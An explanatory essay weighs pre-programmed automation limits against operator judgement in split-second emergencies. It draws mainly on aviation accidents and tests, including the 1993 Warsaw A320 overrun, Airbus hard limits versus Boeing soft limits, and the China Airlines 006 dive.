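# Programmed rules or human judgement in split-second decisions

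## Rules written in advance and decisions made on the spot

Aircraft, power stations, cars and weapons all depend on automatic systems, and some emergencies leave only seconds to respond. The machine then either follows a rule its designers set in advance or does what a person on the spot decides. Engineers, psychologists and pilots have argued since the 1950s about how to divide the work between rules and people. The rules are also human judgements, but designers make them with months to think and without seeing the particular situation in which they will apply.

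### The overrun at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 arriving from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The Polish investigators' report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) published as a transcript, describes the landing second by second.

An A320 has three means of stopping. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after landing and destroy its lift, so that the weight settles on the wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. A pilot who opened the spoilers or reversers by accident in the air could lose the aircraft, and designers had long fitted switches to the landing gear to prevent it, as the Air Line Pilots Association's *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999) explains. On older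 aircraft the pilot could force a way past the lock if a switch failed to register the ground. On the A320 the pilot could not. Its logic, with the flaps fully extended for landing, ran as follows:

- The spoilers would rise only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs had compressed, which took at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots (133 km/h).
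- The reversers would open only if both shock absorbers had compressed.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, would work only once the wheels on both legs had spun up to 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

An aircraft with its weight on both main legs is certainly on the ground, but it can also be on the ground without weight on both.

The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce a wing's lift close to the ground. Pilots who get such a warning often fly faster to keep some speed in reserve, according to the notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, and this crew did so. They did not lose speed as feared, and a tailwind pushed them along. They came down through 50 feet at about 159 knots, when the normal landing speed for their weight was 130. The pilot had banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, so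 the right leg touched first, 770 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. The left leg registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The lock released the spoilers and reversers only then, five seconds after the pilot had pulled the reverser levers to full. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. By then the aircraft had covered well over a quarter of the runway without effective braking, and it left the far end at 72 knots.

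A fast landing on standing water defeated both tests, though they look like independent ways of detecting the ground. Working from the official data, Leyman (1996) estimates in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both legs takes 12.6 tonnes, so even a landing with the wings level would have had to wait about four seconds for them to compress. The wheel-speed test might still have allowed the spoilers to deploy, but the runway was under some three millimetres of water, and the worn, lightly loaded tyres slid over it (aquaplaning) and did not spin up.

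Leyman also calculated how the stopping distance would have changed if one thing had been different. As flown, the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop, and he counts 2,830 as available. If the lock had released when the nose wheel came down, as the rule on the larger Airbus A330 and A340 allows, it would have needed 2,745 metres. Without aquaplaning it would have needed around 2,350. If the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual, it would have needed 2,225, because the slower aircraft would have compressed both legs on landing. He had to guess some of the aerodynamic values, but his model's position for the aircraft at 70 knots is within a few metres of the actual one. Any one of these changes would have prevented the overrun, and Leyman declines to name a single cause.

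He found another weakness, unrelated to the weather. The logic worked only at speeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed crews to add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of eight knots. Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left three. The people who wrote the rule and the people who wrote the airline's instructions had made separate judgements, and the crew had to land within the margin that remained.

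The investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The cockpit displays showed a tailwind well over the permitted 10 knots, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing and climbed away. The investigators counted the braking logic as a contributing factor and noted that the crew could not override it in an emergency. They recommended that Airbus study a way to use spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the aircraft did not meet the criteria, and that the manual state how much extra runway a fast approach needs. Airbus improved the rule instead. The Air Line Pilots Association reports that the later version raises the spoilers slightly when sensors detect weight on only one wheel, which presses the aircraft down until both legs compress. In 1999 there was still no manual override.

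The association, a pilots' union, says Warsaw proves that locking the pilot out only replaces pilot error with design error, since nobody can predict every contingency. It is right about the rule, but it is harder to say whether an override would have saved this flight. On Leyman's figures, braking from the moment the nose wheel touched would have left 85 metres to spare, about one second at that speed. The pilot had the reverser levers at full one second after the nose wheel touched, so an override built into the levers might just have been enough. The association describes a similar override on the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, where pulling the reverse lever past a stop gives full emergency power. A separate switch would probably have come too late, because the crew believed that both legs were down and would first have had to work out that a lock was stopping them.

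So the designers had time to think but did not know the case, and the crew, who had no time, knew it only in part. The crew knew that the runway was wet and that they were fast, which no designer could have known, but they were wrong about the wheels and had not acted on the wind display in front of them. A person on the spot has access to the facts but may not take them in.

### The basic terms

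The operator is whoever is using or supervising the system when the emergency happens, such as a pilot, driver, controller or weapons crew. A programmed priority is a rule or ranking of goals that designers set before the system is used, and it determines what the system does when goals conflict. At Warsaw the goals were to keep the reversers shut in flight and to stop before the end of the runway, and the designers had ranked the first higher.

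An override is an action by which one party, human or machine, cancels or replaces what the other is doing. A pilot overrides an autopilot by switching it off, and a car overrides its driver by braking while the driver is still accelerating. Final authority is the power to decide what happens when operator and machine disagree. The law can give this power to one party while the machine's design gives it to the other. United States regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, but a pilot cannot exercise that authority against a lock like the one at Warsaw.

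That lock was a hard limit, which the operator cannot exceed while the protecting system is active. A soft limit warns or resists, but the operator can deliberately push past it. Airbus also builds hard limits into its flight controls, while Boeing prefers soft ones, such as a control column that becomes harder to move as the aircraft nears the edge of safe flight.

The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the last moment at which action can still help. Warnings that an aircraft is about to fly into the ground come 5 to 60 seconds before impact, depending on the equipment. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, estimates that a pilot whose engine fails during the take-off run has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, choose what to do and begin to stop. Pilots therefore learn a rule in advance. They stop if the engine fails below a speed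 calculated for that take-off, and continue if it fails above that speed. Designers and regulators can write a rule in advance even when a person, rather than a computer, carries it out.

A takeover is the transfer of control from machine to operator while the system is running, and it uses part of the time budget. A false activation is an automatic intervention when there is no danger, or against the wrong danger. Making a system quicker to intervene usually leads to more false activations.

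An operator is in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they can watch the machine and stop it, and out of the loop if they have no part in its actions. Inagaki describes two modes of Aegis, an American naval air-defence system. In one, everything is automatic except that a person must press the fire button, which keeps the crew in the loop. In the other, the ship defends itself without any human intervention, because the crew might not finish the necessary steps in time.

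### Ten levels of automation

A finer scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. A position on it is a level of automation. In the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, the levels are these:

1. The computer gives no help and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
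3. It narrows the set down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its program so decides.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for emergencies, because at level 6 the machine acts if the operator stays silent, while at level 5 it does nothing. According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority up to level 5, and designs from level 6 up break with the principle that the human must always keep it. One of his examples is a system on combat aircraft that warns the pilot of a coming collision with the ground and flies the escape manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond. The operator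 at level 6 can formally veto the action, but if the veto period is shorter than a person's reaction time, the operator has no more control than at level 7.

A level describes one function of a machine, so a single aircraft may have functions at many levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose scheme Inagaki adopts, assign separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Separate levels help describe the Warsaw lock. The pilots chose when to land and when to brake, as they would have at level 1. But the computer alone decided whether the reversers could open, and it ignored the pilots, which is level 10. The scale is better suited to machines that take actions than to machines that block them, as the computer did at Warsaw.

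### What people and machines do better

In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts, working on the future of air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. They wrote that people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively, exercising judgement, and storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part at the right time. Machines were better at responding quickly to signals, applying great force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once.

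The list compares people with the "present-day" machines of 1951, and some of the human entries are now out of date, especially the one about storing information. Inagaki repeats a more lasting objection from the engineering psychologists Price and Sharit, that the list is too general and contains no quantities. Sheridan adds that using it requires data about the particular context, and that most of these data do not exist. The list puts fast response on the machine's side and judgement on the human's, but a pilot sliding along a flooded runway needs both within the same second. The list gives no way to weigh a quick answer that may be wrong against a better one that may come too late.

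The entries also don't hold at all times. People tire and do worse under time pressure, so a task that suits an operator during cruise may not suit the same operator ten seconds from the ground. Inagaki concludes that designers have to ask who does what and when.

### Written rules and trained behaviour

All of this assumes that somebody wrote the rule down. The A320's logic fits into a few lines, so the investigators could read it and find the gap, and Airbus could close it. Trained systems, including much of the software that now drives cars, instead use a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers change those values step by step until the network's responses to many examples or simulated situations score well. The resulting program has no written rule for a particular situation, such as a wet road with a cyclist on the left.

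The designers of such a system still have priorities, but they set them only indirectly, through the examples they collect, the outcomes they reward or penalise, and the tests a version must pass before release. If they want a car to brake in its lane rather than swerve, they can penalise swerving in simulation and train it on more recordings of drivers who braked. They can find out what the car will do in a situation unlike any of these only by testing it, and retraining to correct one response may change others for the worse. They can also put a hard limit, written as a rule, around the trained part, but they have to choose that limit in advance, as the A320's designers did.

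### Four positions

There are four competing views on who should decide. The first is that the operator should have the last word, because no designer can foresee every case. The second is that the designers' limits should be binding, because people in a hurry make mistakes that a limit would have stopped. The third is that authority should depend on the time left and on whether the person or the machine is more likely to be right, so it may pass from person to machine within a single emergency. The fourth is that people should have meaningful human control over the whole system, from design and training to the decision to use it. This means keeping enough influence over the system, and enough responsibility for it, that its acts count as theirs, though supporters of this view disagree about exactly what that requires.

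## The case for giving the operator the last word

People who want the operator to have the last word accept automation and often want more of it. Charles Billings, who studied pilots and their machines at NASA's Ames Research Center, set out their position in detail in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991). He begins with the axiom that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and so must be in command. He derives the rest from it. To command a flight, pilots must be involved in it, and to stay involved they need information about what the automatic systems are doing. They must also be able to monitor those systems, so the systems must behave predictably. Billings also wanted the machines to monitor the pilots, because people fail too, and each side to have information about what the other was trying to do.

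His reasons for putting a person in charge resemble the human side of Fitts's list. He argued that people can pick a signal out of noise and reason under uncertainty, so they can cope with failures that no designer imagined. One of his examples is the engine that broke up on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. He thought computers could handle new situations only in narrow, well-understood fields. That claim is weaker now, since trained systems deal with many situations that nobody described to them. It still holds for the fixed limits in a flight computer, which respond only to the quantities their designers chose to measure.

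### Soft limits on the Boeing 777

Airbus and Boeing both build airliners with fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick or column sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Designers can therefore decide what happens when a pilot asks for something outside the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which the aircraft is safe. The design load limit for these airliners is 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, and regulations require the structure to withstand 1.5 times that, about 3.8 g, before it fails.

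An Airbus will not exceed 2.5 g however hard the pilot pulls, but a 777 pilot about to hit a mountain can pull 5 g if that seems necessary (Evans, 1999, *Safety in Avionics*). As the 777 approaches a limit, the control column gets heavier and the pilot sees and hears warnings. A marker on the display shows how far the nose can rise before the wing stalls, and the column shakes when a stall is close. A pilot who keeps pulling can still stall the aircraft or overstress it. The Air Line Pilots Association found one gap in this scheme, because only the growing weight of the column indicates that the load has passed 2.5 g.

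On some airliners, though not those made by Airbus, a pilot who no longer trusts the flight computers can shut them off with an overhead-panel switch that has a guard to prevent accidental use. The control column then commands the control surfaces directly.

The two companies may not have chosen purely on principle. The association mentions unpublished research by Boeing and another company, Calspan, which suggests that rising force works poorly on a controller that moves only a short distance, such as the Airbus side stick. Boeing also doesn't leave everything to the pilot. Airlines could order one engine model for the 777-200 with its thrust set at 74,000, 77,000 or 84,000 pounds, and a crew with a lower setting could not get the extra thrust even in an emergency.

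Soft limits that an operator can override by force also depend on setting that force correctly. Billings reports that pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 can override its automatic protections by pushing or pulling harder on the controls. After a gust upset an MD-11 flying from Taipei to Anchorage, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the upset to the light feel of the controls at high altitude and found that excessive control movements had made it worse. Nobody on board reported an injury.

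### The arguments

The association's main argument, drawn from Warsaw, is that nobody can predict every contingency. The Airbus A300 is another example. Its designers assumed that the aircraft would never roll faster than 40 degrees a second, even in an emergency, so they programmed a monitor to reset and test itself if it registered a higher rate. During an upset, the pilots temporarily lost all their cockpit displays. An extreme reading probably means a broken sensor in ordinary flight, but it is much more likely to be true in an emergency, when the pilots most need to see it.

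So a hard limit replaces pilots' errors with designers' errors, as at Warsaw. Billings writes that hard limits "place them [designers], rather than pilots, in the position of ultimate command". The person who sets a limit may not have had emergencies in mind. One airline capped the engines of its Airbus A319s at 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft's certificate allowed 23,500 and the engines could produce 30,000. The association says that airlines make such choices to save fuel and prolong engine life. It also reports a simulator trial in which pilots flew an A320 through two programmed windshears with engines about 10% apart in thrust. With the weaker engines, the aircraft lost an average of 495 feet in one windshear and 185 in the other, compared with 395 and 120 with the stronger engines. The MD-90 has an override for forward thrust as well as reverse, so a pilot in trouble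 can push the throttles past a bar and get all the thrust the engines can produce.

Replacing pilot errors with design errors can still be worthwhile, because engineers can correct a design error once for a whole fleet, as Airbus did after Warsaw, whereas each new pilot has to learn to avoid the old mistakes. Critics of hard limits would have to compare the accidents that each kind of error causes to show that the limits do more harm than good. Billings conceded that there is little evidence for either philosophy because these emergencies are so rare.

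Sensors fail as well. Airliners detect an approaching stall by using small external vanes to measure the angle at which air meets the wing. Boeing's head of flight test told the association of lightning strikes that had welded both vanes in place and caused false stall warnings. A protection that relies on such vanes may prevent a crew from flying slowly enough to land if they cannot override it. Some older aircraft had a stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down near a stall, and the crew could not switch it off. When it malfunctioned, they had to keep pulling the column back against it.

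The association applied the same reasoning to a proposal for a very large airliner, the A3XX, that would climb automatically when a ground-proximity warning sounded. Aircraft circling at high altitude while waiting to land have received false warnings, often because the radar altimeter had detected another aircraft below. An automatic climb could then be catastrophic. The association called it "unconscionable" to give a machine that power with no override.

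The association's legal argument rests on US aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3, under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The association reasons that pilots who must answer for the outcome need power over whatever determines it. But regulators have not treated this as a rule about design, since American airlines fly A320s with hard limits under it. SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022), an industry safety measure, calls for protection against stalls and steep banks in new aircraft, "using hard or soft limits". So the argument is really about fairness, and making designers answer for what their limits do would also match responsibility to power.

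### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The thrust of the other three pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it could respond only by trying to roll the aircraft left, and as the speed fell it applied more and more correction until it reached its limit. The captain was attending to the engine and had not used the rudder when, about two minutes after the engine failed, he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, at one point with its nose almost 70 degrees down. It fell about 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes before he steadied it near 9,500 feet. The air loads tore large pieces off the tail and two people were seriously injured, but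 the crew landed safely at San Francisco.

The flight recorder registered loads of 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,000, according to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The association cites the flight as a case where recovery "needed or used" more than 2.5 g. The crew certainly exceeded 2.5 g, but it is much less clear that they needed to.

At the first peak the aircraft still had 30,000 feet below it, but the captain was in cloud and did not know which way up he was. The second pull checked the descent, but the speed then dropped to around 100 knots or less, far below the 155-knot stall speed, and he had to lower the nose again. He regained control only when they came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. With a 2.5 g limit, the pull at 19,000 feet would have used far more height, and it would take a simulation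 to tell whether enough would have been left.

John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Evans that an Airbus would not have got into the dive. As the speed fell, its low-speed protection would have released the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. This is a good reason to have low-speed protection, but an aircraft can have both the protection and an override.

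The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to watch his instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. *A 1985 B747 Incident*, a commentary on the case, calls the pilots' judgement excellent in the final recovery but faulty in three other respects, chiefly in flying too high to maintain altitude if an engine failed. Of Billings's principles, the accident best supports those on information and involvement. The captain had the last word throughout, but the autopilot had been masking a growing problem and he lacked the information he needed to decide.

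### The F-16's deep stall

General Dynamics gave the F-16 fighter hard limits. Its engineers did not predict that the aircraft could enter a deep stall, in which the wing has stalled and the tail has too little effect to bring the nose down, so the aircraft keeps sinking. When this happened in flight, the flight computers, by the association's account, prevented the pilot from using enough control to recover, leaving ejection as the only option. Later F-16s had a manual override.

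The association tells this story briefly and cites no accident report for it, but it is a stronger argument than China Airlines 006 because the limit itself prevented recovery. The pilot needed only to move the controls further than the software permitted, without risking breaking the aircraft. Even so, a pilot in an unforeseen stall would first have to work out, while falling, that the computer was preventing the recovery. Designers added the override after they had learned about the deep stall and had time to think about it.

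Soviet designers let pilots of the MiG-29 and Su-27 go past the normal limits, though the handling grew gradually worse as they did. Mikoyan's chief test pilot, whom Billings quotes, said that this took more effort but let pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative.

### Exceeding a limit and disconnecting a faulty one

The arguments so far support two claims. The stronger is that pilots must be able to exceed a limit that is working as its designers intended, and the weaker is that they must be able to switch off a protection that has gone wrong. Sensor failures support only the weaker claim, and an aircraft with hard limits and a good off switch would meet that requirement. The F-16 case falls between the two, because the software worked as written but its designers had not known about the stall.

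The association asks for a way to override a "malfunctioning" ground-sensing or stall-protection system. It also wants the pilot to be able to exceed limits on engine thrust and structural load even when those limits are working. It opens its paper by saying that pilot authority need not include the ability to endanger the aircraft's structure, but later says that the pilot should have a choice between hitting the ground and risking an overstressed aircraft.

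One argument for giving the pilot the last word uses the A320. The relevant load is the aircraft's weight multiplied by the load factor, n. At a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds, 2.5 g puts 424,375 pounds on the structure, and the 50% safety margin raises that to 636,562. By the end of a flight the aircraft may weigh only 130,000 pounds, so the same 636,562 pounds corresponds to 4.9 g. The height lost in pulling out of a dive at a given speed is roughly proportional to 1/(n − 1), so at 4.9 g the aircraft would need about two-fifths of the height it needs at 2.5 g.

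But an Airbus engineering executive told the association that no engineering analysis supports the 4.9 g figure, because the regulations require only 3.8 g at any fuel load. At 3.8 g the aircraft would still need only a little over half the height. Ron Rogers, who chaired the committee behind the paper, later proposed a side-stick button that would raise the limit to 3 g at the first press and 3.5 g at the second. According to Evans, Lauber replied that the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that Airbus had no data for training pilots to use such a button.

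The two claims are hard to separate in practice, because the pilot has to judge whether a protection is faulty, and the same switch will disconnect a working one. On China Airlines 006, the captain's, first officer's and standby attitude indicators all agreed, but the pilots concluded that they had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and thought the crew had become disoriented. The flight engineer believed the three remaining engines had stopped, when they were running at or near idle. A crew in that state could just as easily have decided that a working protection was broken.

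Billings describes mistakes by both pilots and automatic feathering systems, which turn the propeller blades of a failed engine edge-on to the air to reduce drag. Some of these systems shut down engines that were running normally. In other accidents, the system dealt correctly with the failed engine and the pilots then shut down the good one.

The position of the switch matters too. On the Embraer EMB-145, a small jet airliner, one button on the control column disables the stick pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim. A pilot with seconds left can reach it, but can also press it in a moment of confusion. The 777's guarded overhead switch is harder to misuse but slower to use. The association wanted a quick, "instinctive" cut-out combined with limits like Airbus's. Its test pilots had flown both an A330 and a 777 and preferred soft limits, but they called this a subjective judgement,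 based on the possibility of situations the designers had not foreseen.

### Recent versions of the view

The principle has spread beyond aviation. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give designers fourteen rules of thumb, including "defer to people". Like Billings, they reason that people are always responsible for what a system does and so must be able to take full control of it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts, which supports the weaker claim. They also want designers to help people resist a machine's influence on their judgement when the machine is wrong, and to leave them enough time and attention to step in, because otherwise people will be held responsible for actions they could not have controlled.

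Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles and revised the rules after 21 practitioners, in two groups, had tried them on real designs. The practitioners rated the designs and commented on the rules' wording, which tested whether the rules were usable. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical evaluation.

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, discussed section 91.3 in a conference talk that Aerospace America (2026) reported. She said a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. She also objected to using pilot error as a reason for more autonomy. Something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with it without anyone else noticing, so accident statistics include pilots' failures but not their successes. Her objection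 is fair, although most of those malfunctions presumably give pilots far more than a few seconds to respond.

Pritchett does not think that final authority is enough. She cited the 1951 report by Fitts's group, which found that people are poor monitors, and complained that current designs make pilots wait for rare failures and then step in at once, using skills they seldom practise. In her view, the machine should detect when it is reaching its limits and signal for help.

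## The case for limits the operator cannot override

Bernard Ziegler joined Airbus as chief test pilot in 1972 and later ran its engineering. *A Tribute to Bernard Ziegler* (Malinge, 2021) says he believed that flight computers could keep an airliner inside its flight envelope and so greatly reduce the number of crashes in which pilots lose control. Yannick Malinge worked for Ziegler and later became Airbus's head of product safety. Airbus built hard limits for this purpose into the A320, introduced in 1988, and into every new airliner since.

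The argument is about what a frightened pilot does in the first second or two. A pilot who hears a terrain warning has to climb as steeply as the aircraft can manage. One who pulls too gently may hit the mountain, and one who pulls too hard may stall the wing or overload the structure. Airliners don't usually have an instrument showing the load, so the pilot has to guess. Even the Air Line Pilots Association agrees that fear of overstressing the aircraft can make pilots recover too late or too gently.

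On an airliner with conventional controls, the standard way to escape high ground is to apply full thrust and raise the nose at 3 degrees a second until it is 15 to 20 degrees up. If the control column starts to shake, the pilot holds the nose at the angle it has reached. This is hard to do well because the forces on the column change with speed and thrust. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew pulled up in response to a warning. The investigators calculated that with perfect control of the angle, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point where it struck.

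In an emergency, an Airbus pilot can pull the side stick all the way back and hold it there, and the computers work out how hard the aircraft can safely pull up. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells crews to use full back stick "without any limitation" in this situation. The pilot decides whether to pull up, but how hard the aircraft pulls depends on values that engineers chose years earlier, after many test flights.

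### What the limits are

The association lists most of the limits for the A330:

- **Load:** between −1 g and +2.5 g with the flaps up, and between 0 and +2 g with them extended.
- **Pitch:** the nose no more than 30 degrees above the horizon or 15 below it.
- **Bank:** no more than 67 degrees.
- **Speed:** with the stick fully forward, the aircraft settles at 16 knots, or Mach 0.04, above its normal maximum.
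- **Angle of attack:** a maximum below the angle at which the wing stalls, which varies with the position of the flaps and other conditions.

The bank limit follows roughly from the load limit. In a level turn at a bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ, which reaches 2.5 at about 66 degrees. Up to 33 degrees, the aircraft keeps its bank when the pilot releases the stick. Beyond that, it rolls back towards 33 degrees unless the pilot holds the stick over.

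Three thresholds govern the angle of attack. At the first, the protection engages. At the second, called alpha floor, the engines go to full take-off thrust wherever the pilot has left the thrust levers. The third is the maximum angle. In *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls*, a 2022 talk at the Flight Test Safety Workshop, Terry Lutz explained how engineers choose these values. Lutz flew in the association's tests and later worked for Airbus. Engineers first find the stalling angle in flight for every configuration, then set the maximum far enough below it to allow a small overshoot when a pilot pulls abruptly. They also check how much the aircraft shakes at the limit, because a pilot who feels heavy shaking may expect a stall and relax the stick just when the aircraft needs to climb. Airbus accepts no more than 0.2 g of shaking at the pilot's seat.

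A pilot from one of the certifying authorities slowed an aircraft rapidly and then pulled the stick fully back, a combination that Airbus had not planned for. The protection handled it after a little retuning. Airbus sets the protection's final values only after flights with artificial ice shapes on the wings.

A hard limit can also affect how much structural margin an aircraft needs. US rules require a gap between an airliner's design cruising speed and its design dive speed, in case an upset puts it into a dive. For the A380, Airbus proposed a smaller gap because the flight computers would prevent the pilot from flying the dive described in the rule. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Special Conditions* (2006) required Airbus to show that upsets would stay within the smaller gap, or that the controls would prevent the dangerous ones. It also required the speed protection to be highly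 reliable. An override would let a pilot reach speeds the engineers had assumed the aircraft would never reach, which is a stronger reason for a hard limit than distrust of pilots.

The same document describes a drawback of the A380's controls: over the normal range of speeds, they remove a cue that the aircraft is slowing. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot feels the loss of speed because he or she has to pull harder as the aircraft drops below the speed for which the controls are balanced. The A380's controls rebalance themselves, so the pilot does not have to pull harder. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore required another way to make the crew aware that the aircraft was low, slow and short of thrust.

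The limits also depend on working sensors and computers. Airbus states that all the limits keep working after any single failure, but that some or all may be lost after certain multiple failures. The aircraft then switches from what Airbus calls normal law to alternate law, in which the pilot has to remember the limits and stay within them. Airbus says that since 2020 it has added alerts and protections that still work in alternate law.

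Most of the limits also stop applying if the aircraft is already far outside them. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, a training page for pilots, lists thresholds including a bank of more than 125 degrees, a nose more than 50 degrees up or 30 down, and a speed above 440 knots. Removing these limits gives the pilot more freedom to recover, but the load limit remains, so a crew pulling out of a dive like that of China Airlines 006 would still be held to 2.5 g.

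Pilots also have to notice when a failure has turned the protections off. Airbus tells crews to rely on full back stick, but to begin a stall recovery at once if they get a stall warning, because the warning may mean that the protection has gone. A pilot who was pulling the nose up a moment before then has to lower it. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 stalled their A330 after it had lost this protection, and did not recover from the stall.

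### The terrain-escape flights

The association's pilots tested Airbus's argument in flight. They flew a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle and an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse, after practising in each manufacturer's simulator. Descending at 1,500 feet a minute, well above the ground, they pulled up as though they had heard a terrain warning. In some runs they pulled gently, aiming for the standard 3 degrees a second, and in others they pulled the Airbus stick fully back or the Boeing column aggressively. They flew both aircraft in the landing configuration and again with wheels and flaps up.

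| Aircraft and configuration | Pull (degrees a second) | Height lost (feet) | Time below starting height (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing | 3.2 | 75 | 7.8 |
| A330, landing | 6.0, full back stick | 35 | 5.3 |
| A330, wheels and flaps up | 3.2 | 68 | 5.7 |
| A330, wheels and flaps up | 5.5, full back stick | 40 | 3.4 |
| 777, landing | 4.0 | 50 | 5.7 |
| 777, landing | 7.6 | 67 | 4.8 |
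| 777, wheels and flaps up | 3.5 | 80 | 4.7 |
| 777, wheels and flaps up | 6.0 | 60 | 3.1 |

The association gives the A330's height loss in the landing configuration as 75 and 35 feet in its text, but 82 and 52 feet in a table. Full back stick was clearly better on either set of figures. By the time the gently flown A330 had climbed back to its starting height, the one flown with full back stick was 115 feet above it. Lutz considers that gap more important than the height lost, since a crew in the mountains has to clear whatever lies ahead. The results for the 777 were mixed. In the landing configuration, the aircraft lost more height at first with the harder pull but climbed back sooner.

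The association found that neither company's limits gave its aircraft a distinct performance advantage. The two aircraft differed in weight, and the 777 was flying 50 knots faster in the runs with wheels and flaps up, so the figures allow only a rough comparison. The pilots' performance differed more clearly. They reached their target pull sooner and more consistently on the Airbus. On the 777, the harder pulls often took the nose two or three degrees past the target. In one run the pilot pulled to 30 degrees nose-up and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing, at 105 knots with full thrust. Full back stick took the A330's nose about as high, to between 26 and 31 degrees, but the computers controlled the angle of attack and the pilots reported better, more consistent recoveries.

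The pilots flew only a few runs and were not equally familiar with the two designs. None of them had a licence rating for the 777 or the A330, but all three who flew the A330 had ratings and considerable experience on the A320, which has similar controls. That experience may explain some of the consistency.

The same pilots still preferred soft limits because they worried about unforeseen emergencies, and the flights could not resolve that worry. Terrain escape is one of the two manoeuvres Airbus uses to test its angle-of-attack protection, so the A330 ought to do it well. The flights also never reached the load at which the two designs differ most. The hardest pull was 2.25 g, on the 777, so the flights don't show whether going past 2.5 g would help. The association argued that the last bit of performance, which an Airbus pilot cannot get, might be all that was needed to clear the ground.

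The results did change what the association wanted from Boeing. It suggested that the 777's computers should respond to a sharp pull by automatically delivering the most that the limits allow. A pilot who needed more could then keep pulling. It also wanted the 777 to retract its speed brakes automatically during an escape, as the Airbus does.

The flights also showed that a protection is of little use if the airline doesn't teach pilots to use it. Until the association reported its results, no US airline flying these Airbuses followed the manufacturer's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Lutz says the airlines wanted one escape technique for all their aircraft, so they taught Airbus crews to pull gently, as if the limits weren't there. As at Warsaw, the airlines' manuals did not fit the aircraft's design. United Airlines changed its procedure after the tests.

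### The accident record

Airbus also supports its case with accident statistics. According to Malinge, loss of control caused 0.07 accidents per million flights among jets of the previous generation, compared with 0.01 among jets with fly-by-wire envelope protection. The rate of fatal accidents of all kinds is 0.15 per million flights for the previous generation and 0.04 for jets with the protection.

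These figures support envelope protection, but they don't show that the limits have to be hard. About a quarter of the 15,500 protected jets that Malinge counts were not Airbuses, and Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such protection. Newer jets differ from older ones in other ways, including their displays and warning systems. At 0.01 per million, the 212 million flights by these jets would produce only about two loss-of-control accidents, so one more crash would change the rate noticeably.

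Individual accidents show more clearly how a limit might have helped. On 12 November 2001 American Airlines 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York and flew into the turbulent wake of a Boeing 747. The first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other several times within a few seconds. The tail fin broke off, and all 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The NTSB blamed his unnecessary and excessive use of the rudder. It also cited as contributing factors the airline's training and the design of the rudder controls, which were very sensitive at that speed.

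The fin met the regulations, which required it to withstand one and a half times the load limit, and it failed at about twice that limit. The crew had no need to use the rudder so violently, so a hard limit on rudder use would not have stopped them from doing anything necessary. The accident is therefore good evidence for hard limits, and better evidence than a case in which the pilot had a reason to exceed them.

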